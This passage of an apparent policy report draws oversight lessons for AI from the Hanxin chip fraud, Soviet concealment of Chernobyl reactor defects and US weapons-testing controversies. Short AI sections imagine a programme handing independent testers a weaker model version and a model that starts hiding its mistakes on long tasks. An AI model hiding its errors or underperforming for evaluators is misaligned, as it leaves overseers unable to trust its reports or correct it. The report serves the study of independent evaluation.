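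The panel had reasons not to challenge Chen's claims. It consisted of members of the national academies and leaders of the 863 Programme's chip group, so some were judging a project their own programme had funded. The Monitor notes that reviewers in China seldom challenged scientific claims attached to state grants, especially under titles like "national research". Cao also suspects that fixers, who steer reviews by choosing compliant experts, were involved. The inquiry did not mention any, and he infers their role only from the number of experts and ministries Chen won over.

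### The money and the people who gained

After the launch, Chen obtained more than 40 government research projects, worth over 100 million yuan in total by Cao's count (about $12 million at the time). By 2004, when Chen announced the second and third versions of the chip, his backers included the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the national planning commission and the Shanghai government. His company claimed orders for 3.5 million chips. Each new funder could point to the panel's verdict and the earlier grants, so official support probably came to look like evidence that the chip worked.

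Chen became dean of the university's new microelectronics school and won one of the country's most prestigious titles for young scientists. The university gained a celebrated research centre, which Premier Wen Jiabao visited. Shanghai, which wanted to become a centre of chip-making, had a success to show, and officials could count the chip among their own achievements. None of them stood to gain from a second test, and anyone who asked for one would have had to explain why they doubted a national hero.

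It is harder to see why Chen thought he could get away with it. Cao suggests that Chen meant to use the money to hire better scientists, who might eventually design a real chip. He compares Chen to a concubine in the film *Raise the Red Lantern* who pretends to be pregnant, hoping that her husband's extra visits will make it true. Cao is guessing at Chen's motives, but any ambitious programme may face the same temptation. A manager who expects to have a capability next year can announce it now and use the funding to develop it.

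The government wanted proof that China could match foreign technology, and Chen appeared to supply it. Bai Ruoyun, a media researcher quoted by the New York Times, said that scholars returning from the West received handsome salaries and were expected to produce concrete results. Chen did not need classification to avoid most scrutiny. Publicity brought him more attention, but outsiders could not buy the chip and test it.

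### How the fraud came out

People who knew about the fraud reported it to more than 40 central and local government departments, by Cao's count, and the departments ignored them. China Daily gives December 2005 as the date of the letters that eventually led to an inquiry. On 17 January 2006 an anonymous online post described the deception in detail. The New York Times dates the post to December, but Cao and the Monitor give the January date, so the Times may have confused the post with the letters.

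The Monitor attributes the post to an assistant who apparently feared being implicated, while the Times mentions colleagues who had a dispute with Chen. Whoever wrote it may have had selfish motives, but the central accusation was correct. The university called the accusation pure fabrication and threatened legal action. Chen replied that more than a hundred technicians had worked hard on the chips.

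The 21st Century Business Herald covered the story on ten dates between 25 January and 21 April. The Ministry of Science and Technology had opened an investigation into all four generations of the chip in January, according to The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006). The ministry had helped to fund the project, so it was also investigating its own judgement.

Its experts took about two months. IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher fakes chip* reports that none of the four versions met the specifications Chen had claimed. The latest, which he had presented as dual-core, used a single core from another company. Hanxin 1 could not play MP3 files. That seems to contradict the story of the musical demonstration, but it makes sense if the experts tested a chip that Chen's team had made, not a relabelled Motorola chip.

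The university announced the findings on 12 May 2006 and dismissed Chen as dean and professor. The ministries stopped his funding, demanded money back and withdrew his title, and the government permanently barred him from state-funded research. Three days later, officials would not say whether he would face a criminal investigation, according to AFP's *No word on charges for sacked Chinese scientist* (2006). Cao wrote in 2008 that the state had recovered some of the money but had not prosecuted him. South Korea was more severe with Hwang Woo-suk, who had faked stem-cell research at about the same time. His university published findings within eleven days of setting up an inquiry, and prosecutors charged him with misusing research funds.

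The penalties announced in May, a loss on exposure in the earlier incentive model, fell only on Chen. The experts who had certified the chip faced no announced penalty, so the next panel had little new reason to be careful.

### Research oversight since 2006

Four days before the verdict, about 120 Chinese scientists, many of them at American universities, published a letter asking the government for rules on scientific misconduct and committees to investigate it. In 2008 Cao still found no independent body in China that supervised research and punished fraud.

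China has since introduced many rules on misconduct. A collection compiled by Nanjing Audit University (2025) includes directives from the Communist Party leadership and the cabinet, and a common procedure issued by 22 government departments for investigating misconduct. But universities still do much of the investigating. Under Shanghai Jiao Tong University's trial rules of 2016, one of its own committees receives and investigates complaints about its staff. A whistleblower who followed those rules would complain to the institution that dismissed the Hanxin accusation as a fabrication.

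Funders now also punish people who try to influence reviewers, which is close to what Cao accused Chen of doing. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (2024) named an applicant who organised an online meeting to work out who might review grant proposals, then lobbied several people likely to review his own. It barred him from applying for grants for three years and from reviewing for five. In January 2026 the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission (2026) republished a similar case from a university in the city, which ended in a five-year ban, and promised to publicise such decisions regularly.

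These cases show that the authorities enforce some of the rules, but not whether fraud has become rarer, because better detection would also produce more cases. The most recent large scandal closely resembles the Hanxin affair. On 6 May 2026 Tongji University, where Chen took his first degree, removed the dean of its life sciences school and fired the lead author of a cancer study in *Nature* after an investigation confirmed that the data were fabricated (Caixin's *Elite Chinese University Fires Researchers Over Faked Nature Study*, 2026). The study had passed the journal's peer review. Referees normally judge what they are sent without repeating the experiments, so they can miss a careful forgery.

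### An invited panel or an independent test

In 2003, the panel saw a demonstration that Chen had arranged, using a chip he had supplied and a task he had chosen. Semiconductor Digest (2006) noted that none of the chips could do what Chen claimed, even though the government had said that its appraisers had tested them. Independent reproduction takes control of the test away from the developer, because testers with no stake in the result obtain the product themselves, run tests the developer has not seen, and publish what they find.

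Performance tests alone would not have exposed the Hanxin, because a relabelled Motorola chip would have run unfamiliar programs well. Surprise tests might even have made Chen's claim look stronger. Testers would also have needed to compare the chip with its competitors, as Cao suggests, and to pick samples from a production run. Chen had bought only ten Motorola chips, so he could not have supplied many relabelled samples, and the team's own chips would have failed on performance, as they did in 2006.

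The 2006 inquiry was not fully independent, since a funder ran it, but it still reached the right answer. Its experts examined the chips instead of watching a demonstration. Months of press coverage had also made a favourable verdict risky for the ministry. It is impossible to say whether the examination or the press coverage mattered more.

Claims about AI systems usually get a check closer to the Hanxin panel's review, at least at first. The developer chooses the benchmarks, runs most of the tests and publishes the scores with some impressive examples. Outside evaluators such as METR can often test a model before its release only on the developer's terms. ARC Prize comes closer to independent reproduction when it tests companies' models on its own puzzles. Keeping the questions secret is especially valuable for AI, because a model trained on the answers can score well from memory.

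Once a company releases a commercial model, thousands of strangers also try it on problems that the developer has never seen, and they soon discover whether the claims hold up. The Hanxin never faced this test, and neither would a model that a government programme kept for official use. The programme's overseers might see only a demonstration that its staff had prepared, for an audience that the programme had chosen. A contractor could retrain a freely available foreign model, rename it and present it as original work. The model would pass a performance test because it would work, as the Motorola chip would have.

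Chen exaggerated what his chip could do, but a programme that wanted to look weak could give independent testers a weaker version of its system than its own staff use. To prevent that, the testers would need access to the programme's training records so that they could choose which version to examine.

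## Soviet secrecy about reactor defects before Chernobyl

In the 1980s the Soviet state hid some defects in its nuclear reactors from the engineers who ran them, while also deceiving its treaty partners about biological weapons. By early 1984 the designers of the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl in Ukraine, knew that its emergency shutdown system could briefly raise the reactor's power. The operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 did not know this on 26 April 1986, when one of them pressed the shutdown button seconds before the reactor exploded.

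The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and sets safety standards for it. INSAG-7 reprints two Soviet reports. One is by a commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, who had worked at Chernobyl and may have been inclined to scrutinise the designers closely. The other, by a group that included experts from the industry's research institutes, names the same two defects.

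### Two defects that made each other worse

An RBMK core is a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, with channels through it for uranium fuel and cooling water. The graphite slows neutrons down, which keeps the chain reaction going. The water carries away heat and absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils the power can rise, which makes more steam and raises the power further. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where a "void" is a steam bubble. In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it tends to stop the reaction.

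Engineers use the unit β to measure how much a change, such as a loss of cooling water, speeds up or slows a reactor's chain reaction. β is the small share of neutrons that emerge with a delay after an atom splits, and this delay gives operators time to react. Above 1β, the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that if the core lost all its water, the reaction would speed up at first and then shut down. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed a rise of about 5β instead. The defect grew worse as the fuel aged and staff removed the extra absorbers fitted to a new core.

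The other defect was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Most rods had a 4.5-metre length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, which took the place of water in the channel while the rod was up. When the rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core before the absorber could slow it. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

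The danger depended on the "operating reactivity margin", roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core. Soviet researchers worked out after the accident what the shutdown button would do at different margins:

| Margin | Effect of the shutdown button |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong braking |
| About 15 rods (the permitted minimum) | Less than 1β of braking in the first 6 seconds |
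| 7 rods | Acceleration for the first 8 seconds |

A low margin also strengthened the steam effect. On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while coasting to a stop. The reactor's power had fallen almost to zero, and they had withdrawn rods to raise it. Data from a magnetic tape later showed a margin of 8 rods. Shteynberg's commission found nothing in the readings that called for intervention before someone pressed the button, and concluded that pressing it set off the runaway. The IAEA's advisers were less certain, but thought the rods had probably been decisive.

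### What the designers knew and whom they told

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, Leningrad Unit 1, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call it a precursor to Chernobyl. Officials blamed a manufacturing fault in the channel. But in 1976 a commission set up by the ministry responsible for the design asked for more research on the steam effect and on whether the shutdown system was adequate, which suggests that the commission did not think the channel was the only problem. According to Shteynberg's commission, nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants the real cause.

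Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the 1986 test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the minimum margin of 15 rods was added to the regulations after the Leningrad accident. The operating procedures treated the margin as a way to keep power even across a very large core, and contained no warning that the shutdown system might fail without it.

Engineers found the rod defect in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific manager, warned in a letter that emergency shutdown could add reactivity and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The institute proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn. Shteynberg's commission thought these steps might have prevented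 the accident.

The chief design institute, NIKIET, wrote to the plants on 2 February 1984. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a volunteer's translation of the letter, which it wrongly attributes to Ignalina's operators. The mailing list includes Viktor Brukhanov, Chernobyl's director, so secrecy cannot fully explain why his operators did not know.

However, the letter was reassuring, calling the effect a "known phenomenon" and putting it at just 0.03β for the 24 emergency rods. It said power had never risen when all the rods dropped together, because some were always partway in. At Chernobyl in 1986, almost none of the rods were partway in. NIKIET proposed that RBMK-1000 operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of their 211 rods, but nobody added this limit to the operating procedures. *Prelude*, a blog post about the reactor, blames Chernobyl's managers for ignoring the letter,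 while Shteynberg's commission puts more of the blame on the designers.

In May 1983 a KGB officer described Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the country's most dangerous nuclear plants because their design left no room for a protective shell around the reactor (Samoylov, 1983). This problem was separate from the two defects.

### The Soviet account in Vienna

Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, before Moscow had announced the accident. That August, Soviet experts explained the accident to foreign specialists at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. Their draft report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), attributed it to "a combination of several unlikely events", which the delegation described mainly as violations by the operators.

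The draft Soviet report admitted that the void coefficient could be positive, which the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* treated as a significant concession. But it did not mention the rod defect. It stated that the shutdown system reduced reactivity by 1β per second, enough to offset any rise. That may have been roughly right at the normal margin of 30 rods, which the draft gave alongside the figure, but at the margin on the night of the accident, pressing the shutdown button raised reactivity. The admission about the void coefficient probably made the rest of the account look franker than it was.

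Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the omission. Shteynberg's commission found that reports to the Soviet government had identified design violations by early June 1986. Within a month and a half of the accident, officials had announced repairs for all RBMKs, including keeping most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. They were already correcting the problem with the rods two months before the delegation in Vienna blamed the operators. It is not clear who decided to leave the defect out of the delegation's account.

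The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, accepted most of this account. The advisory group wrote it jointly with the Soviet experts, and the IAEA's board wanted the results before its September meetings. The advisers found the explanation plausible and did not look for another, although they warned that a report prepared so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. They also repeated a false claim, which Soviet experts had made in conversation, that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat.

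Western analysts then tried to reproduce the accident on computers, using real data the delegation had supplied on the rod positions and the distribution of power. Some found that steam alone could not easily account for the surge and suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987. Outsiders could work out that something was missing from the false account because it came with genuine measurements.

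INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and the weak regulation behind it, and called it "reprehensible" that a known defect had gone uncorrected for so long. It also withdrew several charges against the operators. For example, plant rules had allowed the staff to switch off the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's permission, and to disable an automatic shutdown that INSAG-1 had said would have saved the reactor.

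### How much blame the operators deserve

The advisers still thought that the operators had shown very poor judgement. The staff had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts. When they could not restore that power, they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead at 200. They had also let the margin fall well below the minimum. With nearly all the rods fully out, emergency shutdown would have been slow to take effect even if the rods had been well designed. Chernobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, also lists the staff's actions among the causes, along with the rods and the steam effect.

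The operators could not easily see the margin. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes, and no alarm sounded when the margin fell too low. Dyatlov argued that an apparent breach during an earlier phase of the shutdown was a computer error, because the program had ignored 12 partly inserted rods. He had an obvious interest in the question, since a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison, of which he served about three, but Shteynberg's commission confirmed from the control-room log that the program had left out those rods. Dyatlov also disputed parts of INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995.

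The commission also described how a crew that followed the procedures could have reached a similar state. If a fault made the reactor cut its power automatically, the margin could drop below 15 within about an hour, and shutting down at that point might have caused the same runaway. Psychologists who studied Chernobyl's staff found them comparable to staff at other Soviet plants. The operators did break an important rule, but they thought its purpose was to help them control the reactor smoothly. If they had known that it also kept the shutdown system working, they would have had a much stronger reason to stop the test.

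### Why the defects stayed in place

Classification did the most harm after the Leningrad accident, because it kept the cause from the people who most needed to know it. According to a history quoted in the personal blog post *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, Soviet power reactors had at least thirteen serious accidents before Chernobyl, all of them state secrets. But secrecy does not explain why the designers failed to fix the control rods, since they had known about the defect for more than two years before Chernobyl.

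The standing of the design institutes explains more of the secrecy. They worked with the ministry that also built the country's nuclear weapons. Plants needed their approval for major changes, yet the institutes bore no responsibility for safe operation. Senior designers kept insisting that the RBMK was extremely safe. A Kurchatov specialist, quoted by the commission, later wrote that years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced people that good written instructions were enough. The court that convicted Dyatlov tried no designers, so under the earlier incentive model they had little to lose from exposure.

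Production targets influenced both the reactors' design and how staff ran the plants. The designers accepted a high void coefficient to get more energy from each load of fuel. They also built the protection system to reduce power gradually in most emergencies, because a sudden shutdown would disturb the electricity grid. Bonuses and penalties at the plants favoured output over caution.

The lack of an independent regulator was probably the main reason the defect in the control rods went unrepaired before the accident. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry in charge of the reactor's design. Soviet rules required the safety report for a new plant to list every departure from the safety code. The report for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 listed none, and three state bodies approved it in 1975. Shteynberg's commission later found violations of nine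 articles of that code. A strong, independent regulator that knew about the rods could have ordered repairs without making the defect public. The speed of the repairs in 1986 suggests that the main obstacle had not been technical.

### Notification, peer review and the nuclear safety treaty

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the explosion. It requires a government to report the time, place and nature of an accident to the IAEA and any state that may be affected, if radioactivity could cross a border and affect safety there. More than 130 parties have joined, including Russia, the United States and China. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary, and the treaty has no penalties.

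Japan alerted the IAEA on the day the Fukushima emergency began in March 2011. The system worked less well in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. French specialists traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, and suspicion fell on Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied responsibility, and no government reported an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were small, so a state could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone. Because the convention covers accidents, it would not have required the Soviet Union to disclose the rod defect in 1984.

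The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which plant operators founded in Moscow in 1989, deals more directly with what went wrong between Leningrad and Chernobyl. Its members share incident reports, and teams of engineers from other companies visit each plant for two or three weeks to look for weaknesses. Operators must take part in this to be members, but WANO has no legal power over governments. It keeps its findings confidential, which encourages frankness but makes it hard for the public to judge how well the reviews work.

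Tepco, which ran Fukushima, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Before 2011, WANO's reviews focused on how operators ran their plants, with little attention to design, and they did not lead Tepco to protect the site against a tsunami as large as the one that struck it. WANO has since extended its reviews to emergency planning and some aspects of design. Reviewers using the earlier approach might have criticised working habits at Chernobyl and still missed the defect in the RBMK reactor's control rods.

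The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, binds more than 90 parties and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a regulator with enough authority, money and staff, and must keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Operators must report significant incidents to the regulator, and the parties must ensure that operators share lessons with one another. The parties also submit safety reports, normally every three years, and question one another about them.

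Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but its nuclear regulator remained inside the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. Years of peer review did not change that, and Japan set up a separate regulator only in 2012, after Fukushima. In 2015 the parties considered a Swiss proposal for a binding duty to upgrade older plants, but settled for a declaration with no legal force. Critics can cite the convention as a standard, but a government that ignores it risks mainly embarrassment.

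### Running an AI model without the developer's findings

An agency can run an AI model without knowing what the developer has learned about the model's failures. The developer has trained the model and compared many versions of it, while the agency may receive only the finished system and some instructions. Suppose the developer finds that a model starts hiding its mistakes during tasks longer than eight hours, but tells the agency only to keep tasks under eight hours. An analyst with an urgent ten-hour job might assume the limit is there to save computing power and ignore it, much as Chernobyl's operators misunderstood the 15-rod rule.

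Companies publish safety reports on many of their models, which makes them more open than the RBMK's designers were. But a version adapted for classified work may behave differently from the one in the public report. Classification may also prevent an agency that sees a model fail on a secret network from telling the developer or another agency that uses the same model. To avoid repeating what happened between Leningrad and Chernobyl, an agency would need the test findings for the exact version it runs, the reason for each operating limit, and a secure way to warn other users.

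## American weapons tests and the independent testing office

In 1983 the US Congress created an office to check the Pentagon's weapons tests independently of the weapons' developers. The Soviet reactor programme had no such office. Two weapons programmes of the period show the problems such an office faces. The Army kept buying the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun while it performed badly in tests, and the new office's verdict helped end the programme in 1985. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of missile-defence tests, the military prepared to fake a success to deceive the Soviet Union and did not tell Congress.

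### Buying the Sergeant York before testing it

The Army wanted the Sergeant York to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The weapon mounted a radar, a computer and two 40-millimetre guns on an existing tank chassis, and the Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion. The best record of what followed is *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which was called the General Accounting Office until 2004.

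Large Army weapons took about 12 years to reach the troops, and the Army hoped to field this gun in six and a half. It chose proven components, planned to start production before development had finished, and left the two competing contractors largely alone apart from a two-day review at each company every three months. The Army also restricted access to the companies' information to protect commercial secrets, so only a few of its own people were monitoring the gun's progress. GAO thought this had encouraged unwarranted optimism.

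The restrictions also hurt the programme. In 1978 the project manager warned that there might be too little information to justify funding requests. The lack of data did contribute to the loss of the first year's production funds, which delayed the decision to start production by 18 months.

Ford Aerospace won the contract in May 1981. The contract gave the Army three options to buy batches of guns at fixed prices, and each option came up on a set date, whatever the tests had shown. In January 1982 the Army finished a test meant to confirm that Ford had corrected the prototype's known faults. The test did not confirm this, but the Army bought the first 50 guns in May. The Army's testers later abandoned a longer reliability test because they judged the prototype unfit for it. Pentagon officials said that constant testing had nearly worn out some of its parts.

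GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) called for proof of reliability before the next purchase. The Army bought another 96 guns that year. The Pentagon answered such warnings by saying that the technical risks did not justify a delay and that keeping to the schedule would save money. The fixed prices held down costs, but they also gave officials a reason to keep buying a gun that might not work.

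### What the Army told Congress

The Army summarised its test results for Congress in Congressional Data Sheets. Connor (1984), a senior GAO official, told a Senate committee that the sheets his staff reviewed had left out test limitations and safety problems. In one test, the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive the Sergeant York gun 4,000 miles. It ran short of time and fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun travelled less than 300 miles because its systems kept failing. In the Data Sheet, the Army said only that there had been fewer "events" than planned.

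That was true, but a reader could not have guessed from it that the gun had covered less than 8% of the distance because it kept breaking down. Whoever wrote the sheet may have wanted to protect the programme. The omission may also have been innocent, since several Army groups were testing the weapon and reporting separately, and Connor said nobody was responsible for working out what their results meant together.

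In a five-day test in July 1984, the gun hit moving targets but had trouble keeping up with the tanks it was supposed to protect. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, postponed the third purchase and ordered more realistic trials, which cost $54 million. Congress let the programme continue but, according to Time, would release the money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met its contract specifications.

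### Four evaluations of the same battle test

The Army ran two kinds of test in 1985. A developmental test measures a weapon against its specifications under controlled conditions, and the Sergeant York met 141 of 163 (87%). But Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 it missed particularly significant. For example, the system that powered and moved the gun lasted an average of 36 hours between failures, when the contract required 260.

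In an operational test, soldiers use a weapon in conditions as close to combat as safety allows. From April to June, the Sergeant York defended a force against simulated air attack in 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. The Army compared the results with those of the Vulcan, the gun it would replace. To pass, the Sergeant York had to keep the force's losses 27 to 36% lower than the Vulcan did.

GAO describes three Army evaluations of the Sergeant York gun, each more favourable than the one before. The centre that made the first doubted that 51 trials were enough, so it gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 chances the gun had to engage an aircraft. It concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational testing agency then dropped some trials in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat. The gun passed on this smaller sample, although the agency acknowledged that the pass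 mark had limitations. The office of the Secretary of the Army completed the third evaluation on 22 August, and it became the Army's official position. The office called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention the limitations of the pass mark.

The Pentagon objected to GAO's description, saying that the first evaluation was never meant to be final and that the last one used more and better data. That may be true, and later analyses often differ from early ones for good reasons. But the later evaluations did not solve the small-sample problem, and the second made it worse.

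The Pentagon's new testing office reviewed the same data as the Army and found that the gun was only a marginal improvement, did not adequately protect friendly forces and broke down too often for combat. Helicopters could stay beyond the gun's range and still destroy the troops below. Even the Army's testing agency had found that the gun was available no more than 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%. The agency estimated that the figure would fall to 33% if it included time waiting for parts and paperwork.

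The office's own evidence had weaknesses. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the office's director, John Krings, had conceded in a letter to Denny Smith, a congressman who had criticised the gun, that the live firing at target aircraft had significant limitations. Krings thought evaluators could allow for these limitations. The office's judgement was still more cautious than the Army's, and Weinberger accepted it.

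Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August. The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion and received 64 guns by GAO's count, or 65 according to the newspapers. He expected the cancellation to save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). Ford Aerospace maintained that the gun had met the contract's specifications, which the developmental test contradicts. But the company had reason to rely on the contract, because its warranty covered performance against specifications in controlled tests. If the gun met them but was useless in battle, the government had no claim.

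Two of the best-known stories about the Sergeant York are anecdotes, and the case against the gun doesn't depend on them. The *Christian Science Monitor* editorial *Scrapping the York gun* joked that it had at one stage threatened latrines more than enemy aircraft. Defense Media Network reports that it once swung its guns towards an audience that included congressmen, causing several minor injuries as the visitors ran for cover. The same article says about 50 guns had been produced when Weinberger cancelled the programme, which is too low, so its other details need some caution.

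### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Early missile-defence interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not be relied on to hit their targets. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army tried to destroy a missile by colliding with it, using an infrared sensor on the interceptor to find the target by its heat. The Army made four attempts over the Pacific in 1983 and 1984, and the first three missed. *The first ‘hit-to-kill’ kinetic energy interceptor missile*, a history by the Army's own SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office, describes the fourth as the first successful interception of its kind.

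Officials planned to use the first tests to deceive the Soviet Union. They placed explosives on the target so that a near miss would look like a hit. They hoped to influence arms-control talks and affect how much Moscow spent on countering American defences, according to the European Stars and Stripes' *Star Wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive Soviets* (1994). The interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to have fooled anyone. The newspaper, relaying a New York Times report, said the plan covered three tests, but GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Defense Department had dropped it before the third.

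The public learned of this in August 1993, when four unnamed former Reagan administration officials told the New York Times that the successful fourth test had also been a fraud. By then the country had spent about $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the wider missile-defence effort known as "Star Wars". The officials said the deception had misled Congress and helped to win funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. One scientist told the New York Times, "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions." The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that Weinberger denied the allegation and that Les Aspin, then Secretary of Defense, ordered an inquiry.

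Senator David Pryor asked GAO to investigate. It published its findings in July 1994.

| Question | Allegation, 1993 | GAO's finding, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the fourth test part of the deception plan? | Yes, officials rigged it | No, they had already dropped the plan |
| How did the interceptor find the target? | Radio beacons guaranteed that the missiles would meet | Its own infrared sensor guided it |
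| Did it hit the target? | The apparent success was a fraud | Yes, and the collision destroyed the target, with no help from explosives |
| Did officials deceive Congress about the result? | Yes, and the false success helped to win money | No evidence that they did, but they never disclosed the deception plan |

GAO's account of the collision is much stronger than the accusers', because GAO had the test data and the programme's records, while the accusers were anonymous. But GAO also found that officials had made the target more visible to the infrared sensor before the fourth test, which supports part of the accusers' complaint. GAO considered the change reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work. It concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the test, although they had not told Congress about the change.

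Pryor still thought that the more visible target belonged to a pattern of deception. One can accept GAO's findings and agree with him in part. The interceptor did hit its target, which was the experiment's aim. But a senator deciding whether to pay for a defence against Soviet missiles would have wanted to know that the Army had made this target easier to find. Leaving that out gave Congress too favourable an impression of how close the technology was to working in war.

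### Why Congress hears what Moscow hears

If an interceptor had passed close enough in 1983 for the explosives to fake a hit, the Army would have faced a hard choice about what to tell Congress. Soviet officials could read American newspapers and the published records of congressional hearings, so members of Congress who knew the truth would have had to discuss the hit in public as if it were real. If they had cut the programme's funding instead, Soviet officials might have wondered why.

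The Army could have secretly briefed a few senior members of Congress. The other members would then have voted based on a test result that their leaders knew was false. If a colleague had cited the result in a debate, the leaders could not have corrected it without exposing the plan.

The programme's staff would also have had a reason not to tell Congress about the deception. A faked hit would help the budget as much as it would help deter Moscow, so nobody whose job depended on the programme would hurry to correct it. According to the Los Angeles Times, one military officer said that the deception was not designed to fool Congress but that people had used it improperly. GAO found no evidence of such misuse in the fourth test. Still, the officer's account is a convincing description of how such plans go wrong, because an official who wants to mislead Congress about a weapon can say, perhaps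 sincerely, that the false statement is meant for the enemy.

Missile-defence officials also overstated test results without any plan to deceive Moscow. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) examined seven flight tests between January 1990 and March 1992, and found that officials had inaccurately described some of the results of four. They claimed, for instance, that one interceptor had distinguished a target from other objects when it had not. They called a test of Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed space-based interceptor, 90% successful after reducing the test's objectives. They also said that the first phase of testing was complete, although they had never tried the tracking software or carried out the harder daytime tests. They accurately described the tests that plainly failed, perhaps because a failure such as an explosion at ignition is hard to misrepresent.

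### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the office that helped to stop the Sergeant York. The president appoints the director with the Senate's approval, and the director reports to the Secretary of Defense rather than to the officials who develop and buy weapons. The armed services carry out the tests, but for major weapons the director decides whether the test plan is good enough, has access to the data, and writes a separate evaluation. The director also sends Congress an annual report.

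The office's main power concerns production. As GAO described the 1983 law, the Pentagon could not begin full production until the director had reported to the Secretary and Congress that the tests were adequate and had confirmed that the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. Under the current law, the director must give an opinion on both points, favourable or not, so an unfavourable report does not legally prevent production. But a Secretary who goes ahead anyway knows that Congress has the objections in writing.

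The law allows limited production before that report, but limited production can still include many weapons. A congressional source complained to the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the Pentagon would have bought half the units by the time it held an operational test. GAO recommended that accelerated programmes identify major weaknesses before even limited production begins. The problem has persisted. The manufacturer of the F-35 fighter had delivered nearly a thousand aircraft by the time full production was approved in March 2024. Approval took that long mainly because the office could not complete its evaluation without a series of simulated battles, which were years late.

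The Sergeant York case is good evidence that an independent evaluation can change a decision. Weinberger had a favourable evaluation from the Army and an unfavourable one from the director, both based on the same test, and he accepted the director's. He was also under pressure from Congress and, as the Monitor's editorial pointed out, had to find savings in a budget that was no longer growing.

The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, is a less clear case. In November 2000 the director reported that it was not suitable for service because it was too unreliable and hard to maintain. The Pentagon put off full production until 2005, but a crash that killed four Marines in December 2000 would probably have forced a delay anyway. Weeks after the crash, the Marine Corps removed the commander of the Osprey squadron over a recording in which he told his staff to falsify maintenance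 records. The director had been right about reliability even though some of the people supplying the data had a reason to hide the problem.

The office had no permanent director until April 1985, four months before the Sergeant York decision, and was short of staff for its first few years. In 1988 GAO reported that the office had grown to more than 40 people, but that the planning of the tests it oversaw had significant problems. Because the office depends on the armed services to run the tests, its evaluations can be no better than those tests.

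### The staff cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, cut the office from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He also cut its support from contractors. He said an internal review had found that the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

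Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. He warned that such a small office might not be able to oversee critical programmes, which would put soldiers and public money at risk.

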